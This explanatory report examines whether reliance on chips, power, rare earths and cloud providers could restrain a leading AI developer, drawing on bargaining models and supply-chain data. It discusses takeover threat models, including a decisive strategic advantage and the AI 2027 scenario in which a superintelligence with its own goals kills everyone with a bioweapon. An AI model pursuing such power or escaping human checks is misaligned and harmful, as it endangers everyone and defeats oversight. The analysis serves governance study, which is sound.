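# Physical bottlenecks as a check on a leading AI developer

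## What is the argument that physical needs could restrain an AI developer?

An AI developer trains large AI models and sells access to them. Training and running these models takes specialised chips, electricity and buildings to house the chips. Using the models for physical work also takes laboratories, factories, and permission to test products on people. Most developers own little of this and buy what they need from companies in many countries, under rules that governments write. Some people who follow the industry find this reassuring. They reason that even a developer far ahead of its rivals would still depend on sellers and officials who could refuse it. Others think a sufficiently capable AI would get round such obstacles within months.

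### The worry

The fear is that a small lead could turn into a very large one. This fear starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at outperforming at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because this definition leaves out physical tasks, an AGI might run a research programme and still be unable to lay a brick.

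A developer with such a system could put millions of copies to work on better algorithms. Better algorithms would make the copies more capable and cheaper to run, which would speed up the work again. This rapid, self-reinforcing progress, with no increase in chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives a condition for it. If doubling research effort on the same number of chips at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, the process sustains itself until it meets some other limit. The article cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research institute, that the most likely result is three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years' worth is possible. Algorithms have been getting about three times more efficient each year,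 so three years of progress would let the same chips run about 27 times as many AI workers, or 270 million instead of 10 million.

Suppose this happens at the leading developer, the company (perhaps with a state behind it) whose AI is clearly ahead of all others. The laggard, the next-best developer, might be only months behind, but those months could now cover years of progress. The leader could undercut other firms in any business that depends on thinking, and outbid its rivals for chips because it would get more out of each one. Governments would have reason to worry too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that a laboratory with superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task, could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or design new weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage,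 a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats a milder version, in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very bad.

The worry became a public dispute in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said it "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Amodei acknowledged in a post on the social network X that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, and that freely available models would only shift some of it to whoever holds the most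 chips. Baker himself doubted that one firm could replace all the others, and he gave a physical reason. He said Anthropic was a long way from recovering rockets, and his host added that it was not about to deliver anyone's lunch (瓦砾村夫, 2026, *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*).

### What a frontier developer buys today

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 show how much it depends on other companies. It had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay three cloud providers a minimum of about $276 billion even if it leaves the capacity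 idle: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX give it access to up to $120.5 billion more in compute (processing capacity) on Nvidia chips through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic has started leasing data centres more directly to reduce its dependence on them, but outside partners will still find the land, secure the power and run the buildings.

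### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the reassuring argument runs like this:

1. Cognitive work alone makes nothing physical. A model can design a drug or a robot, but someone has to make it and test it.
2. The physical inputs belong to other people, in many countries.
3. Those people can refuse to supply them, or can set conditions.
4. Getting round a refusal takes a long time, and the delay lets rivals and governments respond.

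Each step is plausible, and each can fail.

It is hard to dispute that AI needs physical labor to carry out its plans. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots, an intelligence explosion would fizzle once extra thinking ran out of uses. Everyone might already have a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, and one more chip would earn less than it cost. But a developer could gain a good deal of power without making new physical objects, since breaking into computer networks, lobbying and AI research are all cognitive work. Humans could also do physical work in place of robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes AI directing manual workers through phones with cameras and microphones, and offers a guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold by doubling output per worker, tripling output through better-run firms, and doubling the number of people in manual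 jobs. These multipliers are rough and assume that ordinary firms could match the best ones. The leading developer would also need the workers' employers to agree, so a lot depends on who owns those firms.

Others own most of the physical resources an AI developer needs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies chokepoints, the steps in a supply chain that a few actors control and that are slow to replace. It reports that a single firm sells about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, and that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Outside the chip industry, the gap between a developer and everyone else is even wider. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and other durable equipment) at about $400 trillion, so even a company that spent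 $1 trillion a year on it would stay far behind everyone else combined.

Ownership can change, though. A leader that started with $1 trillion of equipment and used it to build more would pass the rest of the world after nine doublings. Yearly doublings would leave plenty of time to notice, but with monthly doublings the leader would be ahead in nine months. Davidson, who wrote the piece, first thought monthly doublings unlikely, then added that they look more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first. The premise also depends on which company leads. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so it would already own much of what Anthropic rents, although it would still need Asian factories to make the chips.

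*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that governments can restrict exports of chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud services, and that firms can decline to serve particular customers. This can give them leverage, which is the ability to change what another actor does by threatening to withhold something it needs. Suppliers already attach conditions. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This is evidence that a supplier can set conditions to protect its money, but much weaker evidence that one could stop a developer from doing something dangerous, or would try to.

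A supplier's power also depends on which side can better bear a breakdown in trade, since a supplier that refuses to deal loses more as the leader's AI becomes more valuable. Forethought expects very large gains from trade after AGI. For example, a German manufacturer with machines and workers and an American AI company with know-how would both want a deal. If only one company could offer that know-how, it might charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain. Something like this dependence on the AI developer has already appeared. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the British government, partly in response, began to assess how much the country would lose without the best American models, according to Kahn.

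Then there is the matter of time. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the whole problem as a race. A leader wins if it passes a self-sustaining threshold of power before others recognise the threat, coordinate and act. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all expanded quickly, then slowed, and the pause gave unlikely allies time to combine against them. On this view physical bottlenecks are valuable because they force the pause. (All three lost, so they are poor evidence on how often a slow expansion succeeds.)

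But the pause helps only if others use it, and institutions often move at a fixed pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American drug regulator, which held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it must announce such meetings 15 days ahead. A cut-off also affects mainly supplies the leader has yet to receive. Governments could track new high-end AI chips fairly easily because so few plants make them, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Tracking chips that buyers already hold is considerably harder. A leader with a large enough stock might do most of what it wanted before a shortage slowed it down.

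### Three claims that people run together

The claim that physical limits will keep AI companies in check can mean that the limits slow the leading developer down, give other people leverage over it, or last long enough to matter. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

A slow physical process does not necessarily give anyone leverage over an AI developer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics far more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. If an experiment takes a year because cells grow slowly, nobody can offer to shorten it in exchange for good behaviour. A developer that is behind has to wait the same year, so the delay helps it catch up only if the leader reaches the obstacle first.

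A supplier can also have leverage without slowing the leader down. If it could refuse to supply the leader but settles for a concession instead, the leader loses no time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and American construction is probably enough to support runs of about 10 gigawatts. The report concludes that energy will probably not stop the growth of compute before the end of the decade, and that developers can likely overcome the obstacles in chip production too. This is fairly strong evidence that a general shortage will not soon hold the leader back. It has almost no bearing on leverage, because the owners of power stations and chip factories could still threaten to withhold their output.

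A developer's dependence on suppliers would need to last longer in a slow transition than in a fast one. The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most cognitive and then most physical work. Two years of dependence might cover the dangerous part of a fast transition, but would help little in a twenty-year one unless governments used that time to set up a more durable check. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries in advance. That would give more countries leverage, but would not by itself make the leverage last.

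### Three positions

People disagree mainly about how soon a leading developer could do without other people's factories and workers. It would no longer need them after an industrial explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour.

Some expect the physical world to be a lasting check. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes closest to being a prominent holder of this view. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, Clark predicted economic growth of 3 to 5 percent rather than the 20 to 30 percent that some technologists expect, partly because the physical world resists digital change. His forecast is about growth, and doesn't by itself show that suppliers would keep their leverage over a leading developer. The view has other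 support. 80,000 Hours concedes that most economists remain sceptical of explosive growth, and that there may be enough jobs that robots cannot do, or that the law forbids them to do, to prevent an industrial explosion from starting.

Forethought holds that physical needs would restrain a developer, but only between the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion. Its researchers expect the industrial explosion to begin later and run more slowly at first, because cognitive tasks provide far more training data than physical ones, and because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model at once, whereas building millions of robots would take years. Later, with better technology, the number of robots might double in weeks or even days. Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a single company would outgrow the whole world. Epoch AI, a research group that models the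 economics of AI, describes a slower version in which chips and robots limit the pace and the acceleration is spread over 5 to 20 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, considers the check close to negligible. The project's scenario, *AI 2027*, belongs to what 80,000 Hours calls the "faster" camp, which expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. Pethokoukis (2026) summarises the scenario's two endings. In one, a superintelligence with goals of its own kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a committee of American officials and company leaders controls the superintelligence and could use it to rule as dictators. No supplier or foreign government stops the leader in time in either ending. The first ending would not even require an industrial explosion, because making a bioweapon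 takes a laboratory and some materials, so control over chip factories and power stations would offer little protection.

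## When does dependence on a supplier give that supplier power?

Needing a supplier often gives that supplier no power, though the dispute over how long a leading developer would need other people's factories rests on the assumption that it does. An AI company needs office chairs, but no chair maker can tell it what to do, because the company would buy its chairs from somebody else. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) point out in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that the target of a threat complies only if refusing would leave it worse off. A supplier's power therefore depends on the buyer's fallback, which is what the buyer gets if the two sides make no deal.

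### Six conditions

A threat to withhold an input is strongest when:

1. few firms or countries sell it, so the buyer can't go elsewhere;
2. the buyer would need a long time to make it, design around it, or find and approve a new seller;
3. the buyer has only a small stockpile;
4. the seller can afford to carry out the threat, and the buyer believes that it would;
5. meeting the demand costs the buyer less than going without, and the buyer expects supply to resume if it complies;
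6. the holders of the input, if there are several, can act together.

Clayton and colleagues give a formula for how much the lack of substitutes matters. In their model a powerful state cuts off some of a country's imports, and the country loses

β / (σ − 1) × log(1 / (1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that went on those imports, σ measures how easily other goods can replace them, and β captures returns to scale. For the same spending share, lowering σ from 2 to 1.1 makes the loss ten times as large. If σ is 1 or below, production stops. An input can therefore be vital and still cost very little. *Artificial Intelligence* applies this to minerals. If a metal accounts for 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only about 0.1 percent, but without the metal the factory can't make the chip at all.

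A near-monopoly may give a supplier much less power than a complete one. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that a state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. According to an IMF (2026) article on the same idea, leverage falls quickly once the state's share drops to about 85 percent, and a rival provider with 10 percent of the market can shield a medium-sized economy from much of the pressure. These numbers are for financial services and may not carry over to AI, because a rival with 10 percent of the market can handle all of a medium-sized country's business but could not supply a developer that needed a fifth of the world's AI chips.

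Refusing to sell also costs the seller money, so the seller may back down. A state that threatens many targets over many years has a reason to follow through even at a loss, because backing down would make its later threats less believable. A chipmaker with one enormous customer has less reason to follow through, since it has less of a reputation to protect and would lose more revenue.

A breakdown in trade rarely hurts both sides equally. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models a complete break in trade between every pair among 80 economies. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other relative to the size of its economy. Canada or Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less. Much of this difference comes from size, because the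 same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. Similarly, a very rich developer could outlast a small supplier in a dispute even if both lost the same amount of money.

An American threat during the Suez crisis of 1956 met the conditions. The United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under speculative attack, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal. Britain had no other lender to turn to in time, and the Americans could easily see whether the troops had left.

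### Hubs and joint threats

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states come to hold this kind of power in an open world economy, and called it weaponized interdependence. Money, goods and data tend to flow through a few hubs, partly because concentration is efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) points out that a buyer that can get the same thing through several hubs is safe from any one of them, but pays for the spare capacity.

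Both effects could apply to an AI developer. A government with authority over the big cloud companies could find out how much compute the developer rents, and could later order the companies to stop renting to it. The information might matter more at first, since a government that doesn't know a developer is pulling ahead has no reason to threaten it.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how a state could combine many threats into one. In the model, a firm buys inputs from several suppliers and can cheat any of them by not paying. A cheated supplier never sells to the firm again, but losing one supplier may not be enough to deter cheating. A powerful state can ensure that a firm that cheats one supplier loses many. It can then use the same threat to enforce its own demands, and the firm complies as long as that costs it less than losing all those suppliers.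 The state gains most when the threat covers as many suppliers as it can include. The United States has used this kind of pressure to make foreign banks give up business that was legal in their own countries, such as financing trade with Iran.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to restrain an AI developer, because no single supplier would need complete control of supply. But the model assumes a state that can already coordinate everyone, whereas a developer's suppliers are in several countries with different interests, and each would profit by selling while the others refused. The simpler 2025 model leaves out both how coalitions form and whether threats are believable, which may be the hardest parts in practice.

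A state also has to choose whether to threaten a firm or the firm's government, and another paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compares the two. A firm considers only how a demand affects itself, so it may agree to one that mainly hurts other people. A government is harder to exploit like this, but it can give orders to companies that the foreign state cannot pressure directly. A country that sells nothing to an AI developer might therefore still be able to put pressure on it through the developer's government.

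### A bargaining example

Suppose a developer and a supplier can make a deal worth 100. Without it, the developer would get 40, perhaps by using older parts, and the supplier would get 30 by selling elsewhere. Together they gain 100 − 40 − 30 = 30 from the deal. If they split this gain equally, the developer ends up with 40 + 15 = 55 and the supplier with 30 + 15 = 45.

Then the developer learns to make a worse version of the part itself, and its fallback rises to 65. The gain from the deal shrinks to 5, and the split becomes 67.5 and 32.5. The developer still buys the part, but on better terms because it could now manage without the supplier.

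A joint threat, by contrast, shifts the split toward the supplier. If the supplier's government could also cut off the developer's cloud computing, the developer's fallback might fall from 40 to 10. With the supplier's fallback still at 30, the gain from a deal would be 60, and the developer would get 40 and the supplier 60.

### Price and conduct

The leverage discussed so far is over price, which lets a supplier take a larger share of the developer's income. A supplier with leverage over conduct can change what the developer does, for example by making it postpone a training run or admit inspectors. The hope that physical needs will restrain a leading developer depends on this second kind of leverage.

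The same numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the supplier gives up its high price and demands a delay instead. It won't accept less than 30, so the developer can keep at most 70. With a fallback of 40, the developer will put up with a delay that costs it up to 30 and will walk away from anything worse. Once its fallback is 65, the limit is 5. The supplier's income has fallen by a little more than a quarter, from 45 to 32.5, but the most it can demand has fallen by five-sixths. And a developer that expected a training run to bring it enormous wealth or power might put the cost of a delay far above 30 in the first place. (A government that wanted the delay for its own sake could push further than a company, because it might accept less than 30 in money.)

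Most suppliers are companies, and would rather have money than a say in how the developer behaves. A chipmaker that earns a great deal from the leading developer also has a stake in its success, and might lobby against a government that wanted to threaten to cut off the developer's chips. Promises about conduct are also harder to check than payments. The developer could promise to delay a training run, receive its chips, and start the run anyway.

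A state can also gain leverage over a buyer's conduct, without earning anything, by banning exports until the buyer changes a policy. China did roughly this with rare earths.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mined 61 percent of the world's supply and had 91 percent of its refining capacity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency estimates cited by Sadden (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* reports that magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, and that recyclers collect fewer than 5 percent of old magnets.

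In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Exports fell sharply and carmakers slowed production. Shipments recovered in June and July as the two governments eased the dispute, although European parts makers still complained that approvals were inconsistent. In October China announced broader rules that covered five more rare earths, along with processing equipment and technology. The rules also covered goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A factory in one foreign country would have needed China's permission to export such goods to another.

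China suspended the October rules three weeks later, on the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, according to eNCA's *China says suspends some rare earths-related curbs for 1 year*. The two leaders extended their tariff truce, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). The United States also halved a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and paused for a year a rule that applied its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

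China has since prolonged the freeze by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes a similar extension for a 2024 ban on selling gallium and other metals to the United States. The April 2025 licences were never suspended, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In early December 2026 the position was:

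| Chinese control | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 ban | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended until January 27, 2027; ban on sales to military users remains |
| April 2025 licences | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 rules | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some foreign-made goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

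*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) cites the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that, because targets almost never comply in full, pressure should be judged against what would have happened without it. By that standard China did well, since the United States changed an export rule as well as its tariffs. But the deal covered many things at once, so nobody can say how much the rare earth threat contributed. The United States also kept its restrictions on advanced chips, which China cares about far more. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). This fits the bargaining example, in that China won concessions the United States could accept but not the one that would have hurt the United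 States most.

The episode also shows the limits of judging power by total trade. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model, the United States is the stronger side against all 79 of its trading partners, including China. But the model simulates a halt to all trade between two countries and sorts that trade into only 50 industries. China withheld only a few metals, which probably cost it little in lost sales, while the buyers had no other supplier.

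### Why using a chokepoint wears it out

A buyer that fears being cut off will prepare in advance. In a 2025 model by Clayton and colleagues, threats to stop selling push firms to move production home, but offers of aid have a weaker effect because they leave the buyer's fallback unchanged.

The rare-earth controls had this effect. By June 2026 the Group of Seven countries had agreed to hold imports of rare earths and magnets from any single country outside the group and its partners below 60 percent by 2030. The Pentagon is backing MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States. Manufacturers can also use less of the metals. *Artificial Intelligence* cites an American government estimate that a doubling of the price would cut the amount of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, in certain magnets by about 43 percent.

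All of this is slow. A new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and the shortages were still disrupting American military and commercial supply chains in October 2026, according to Fulco in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. The dominant seller can slow it further by cutting prices until new competitors fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. In June 2026, soon after the Group of Seven's agreement, China barred exports of materials with military uses, including rare earths, to ten American companies. China cited national security, but the ban also hit MP Materials and the magnet maker USA Rare Earth, two of the firms trying to replace China as a supplier.

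A supplier that wants lasting leverage over its buyers' conduct has a reason to keep its prices low and its threats quiet, because charging as much as it can or cutting buyers off would encourage them to develop substitutes. China's two-month extensions maintain the threat, but they also give buyers a reason to keep investing in alternatives.

Once buyers start developing other sources, the supplier has a reason to press its demands while it still has power over them. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, argue that the United States and its allies need a credible joint deterrent against China while they build their own supply, and that no Western market is large enough to do this alone. A developer that set out to make its own chips would be similarly vulnerable during the transition. For rare earths, that transition is taking years. How long it would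 take an AI developer depends on how much its own AI could speed up the building, which is also the central question in the argument over ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

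## How strong is the hold of chipmakers and their suppliers?

ASML sells its machines to chip factories, not to AI developers. The factories make chips for designers such as Nvidia, which sell most of them to cloud companies, and the cloud companies rent them out. Some of these steps have only one serious supplier, so a refusal to supply anywhere along the chain would eventually affect a developer. How much it would hurt depends on where in the chain it happens and how many chips the developer already has.

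### From lithography machine to data centre

A fab makes chips by using light to print patterns onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. A machine can weigh 165 tons, and ASML sells a few dozen a year.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the world's AI chips, whoever designed them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Most of its factories are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The industry labels chip generations by a size in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same space. Goujon and colleagues found that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, have at 7 nanometres. CEPA,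 a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC is keeping its capital spending near the top of a range of $52 billion to $56 billion and still warns that capacity is tight.

Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), layers of memory stacked beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about 85 percent of it, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip and may have been the tightest bottleneck in late 2025. Epoch AI, in its comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, estimates that Nvidia takes roughly half the world's supply. Even so, Nvidia is reducing the memory on next year's flagship chip because memory has become so scarce and expensive. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. *Artificial Intelligence* puts TSMC's share of that step at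 about 90 percent.

Nvidia designed the chips that provided about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to produce 5.9 million more chips in 2026. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the others. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and Nvidia and AMD each have tens of thousands of employees. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States.

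| Step | Suppliers | Governments with authority | Time to build a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, US | China probably won't have its own before 2030 |
| Making and packaging chips | TSMC, nearly alone | Taiwan, US | More than three years for a new fab, and longer for a newcomer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US | China began to expand production in 2026 and will probably still be well behind in 2030 |
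| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | US, or China for Huawei | A year or more, plus production |
| Data centres | Five companies own 71 percent of computing power | The host country and the owner's country, most often the US | Under two years |

Even an experienced chipmaker takes years to build a new fab. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Data centres take less time to build, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

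The United States appears in every row because it claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. It has used this claim since 2022 to stop foreign factories from supplying China. In practice it needs some cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which can inspect their own companies' shipments and punish violations.

### Aiming at one developer

ASML has a complete monopoly, but it can't easily threaten any particular AI developer because TSMC uses the same ASML machines to print chips for everybody. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC's existing ones would keep running, and chip supply would grow more slowly for all developers, including the leader.

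A cloud company could shut out a single customer within the hour, but that customer could try to rent from another provider. TSMC has almost no competition and makes each chip design separately, so it could refuse one design, either by choice or on a government's order. A chip takes roughly five months to go from blank wafer to finished product, so the developer would feel the loss within half a year.

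If TSMC refused to supply a leading AI developer, some of its chips would probably still reach that developer. Since 2020 Chinese companies have gradually lost the right to have foreign factories make their AI chips. But Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

Refusing to sell to one developer would cost a supplier little now, because chips are scarce. Leaders of most big AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia or TSMC could drop a customer and sell the same output to another. Refusing would become expensive, as losing the largest buyer usually is, if demand slumped or if the leading developer could earn so much from each chip that it outbid everyone else.

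If the leading developer is American, the US government has the most direct hold over it, because it has authority over Nvidia and all five of the big owners of computing power. Foreign governments would have to act through ASML, TSMC or the memory makers. They could try to target one developer's chips, but a general stoppage would hurt every AI company that buys from the same factories, including those in their own countries.

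### Chips that developers design themselves

Several AI companies have tried to depend less on Nvidia by designing their own chips, and Google has gone furthest. Broadcom, which helps develop and supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. That was double the previous quarter's total and roughly a third of what Nvidia produces in an average quarter of 2026. Amazon has its Trainium chips, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom.

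A developer that designs its own chip has a better alternative to Nvidia, so it can bargain for a lower price. It still has no better alternative to TSMC, which also makes Google's and Amazon's chips, or to the three memory companies. Having its own chip may even make the developer easier for TSMC to single out. TSMC can't easily withhold Nvidia's chips from one AI company, because the same chips go to hundreds of customers through many resellers, but a chip that only one developer uses would be much easier to withhold.

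Suppliers have also bought stakes in their customers. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, in which Google and Amazon had already invested. Much of this money returns to the suppliers, since chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has figures. A supplier that cut off a developer it held shares in would lose both the sale and part of the value of its shares.

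But some of these investors also compete with the companies they fund, which creates a conflict of interest, as Marciniak points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). It is hard to say whether Google would prefer to protect its investment or cut off a rival if Anthropic pulled far ahead.

### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

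Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments would struggle to withhold any of them. *Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 paper in which Sastry and colleagues call compute uniquely governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and each draws about as much power as a microwave oven. The buildings that hold them show up in satellite photographs, building permits and electricity demand. Epoch AI, a private research group with no access to secret records, has used such evidence to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. A government with customs records and the power to question electricity companies should do better, though small sites would still be hard to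 find.

Computing power is excludable because a chip is an object that only one party can hold, and a seller can refuse to supply it. By contrast, anyone who obtains a copy of an algorithm can use it, and the original owner may never notice. Renting weakens the seller's control, because a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia without the chip crossing a border.

Computing power can be measured by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second, and officials can write the total into law. Several governments already impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. But the total is only a rough guide to what a developer can do. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change the performance of identical chips more than tenfold, and better algorithms can do the same for training.

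The concentration of the industry makes all this practical, since officials have only a handful of companies to watch.

### What an embargo leaves behind

An embargo stops deliveries, and installed chips keep working. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the world's total stock recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose a leading developer's own stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year, and all deliveries stop today. If g is the yearly growth it would have had, then after t years its stock is this fraction of what it would have been:

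1 / gᵗ

| Years after the cut-off | Stock with deliveries | Stock without | Share of what it would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1 | 6.4% |

The developer has lost most of its expected growth, but it can still do everything it could do on the day the deliveries stopped. People who favour an embargo tend to focus on the lost growth (the last column), and people who doubt it focus on what the developer can still do (the third column).

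The result depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the rate were twofold a year, the developer would have 50 percent after one year and 25 percent after two.

Chip failures slightly increase the embargo's effect. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 percent a year. Many faults clear after a restart or a repair, so the true loss was probably lower. Even at 9 percent, a developer would have 83 percent of its original chips after two years, or about 13 percent of what it would have had without the embargo.

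An embargoed stock of AI chips would probably stay useful for longer than the chips' reputation for going out of date quickly suggests. Epoch AI measured the time from the release of a leading chip to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5. For all notable models, the median was closer to two years. But developers retire old chips from this work because better ones come along, and under an embargo none would. Much of the stock would also be new at the cut-off. If it had grown 2.6-fold in the year before, about 62 percent of its computing power would be less than a year old.

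An embargo hurts the leader mainly by letting others catch up. A laggard whose compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year would match the leader's in about nine months if it started with half as much, and in about eighteen months if it started with a quarter. Catching up in compute helps only if the leader can't use those months to pull further ahead with better algorithms on the same chips.

All of this assumes that the developer controls its chips. A developer that rents chips can also lose the use of those already installed, because their owner can lock it out. The calculation would then start from only the chips the developer owned outright, which for a company like Anthropic are a small part of what it uses. A lockout is a much stronger threat than an embargo on new chips, provided that the owners obey the order to impose it.

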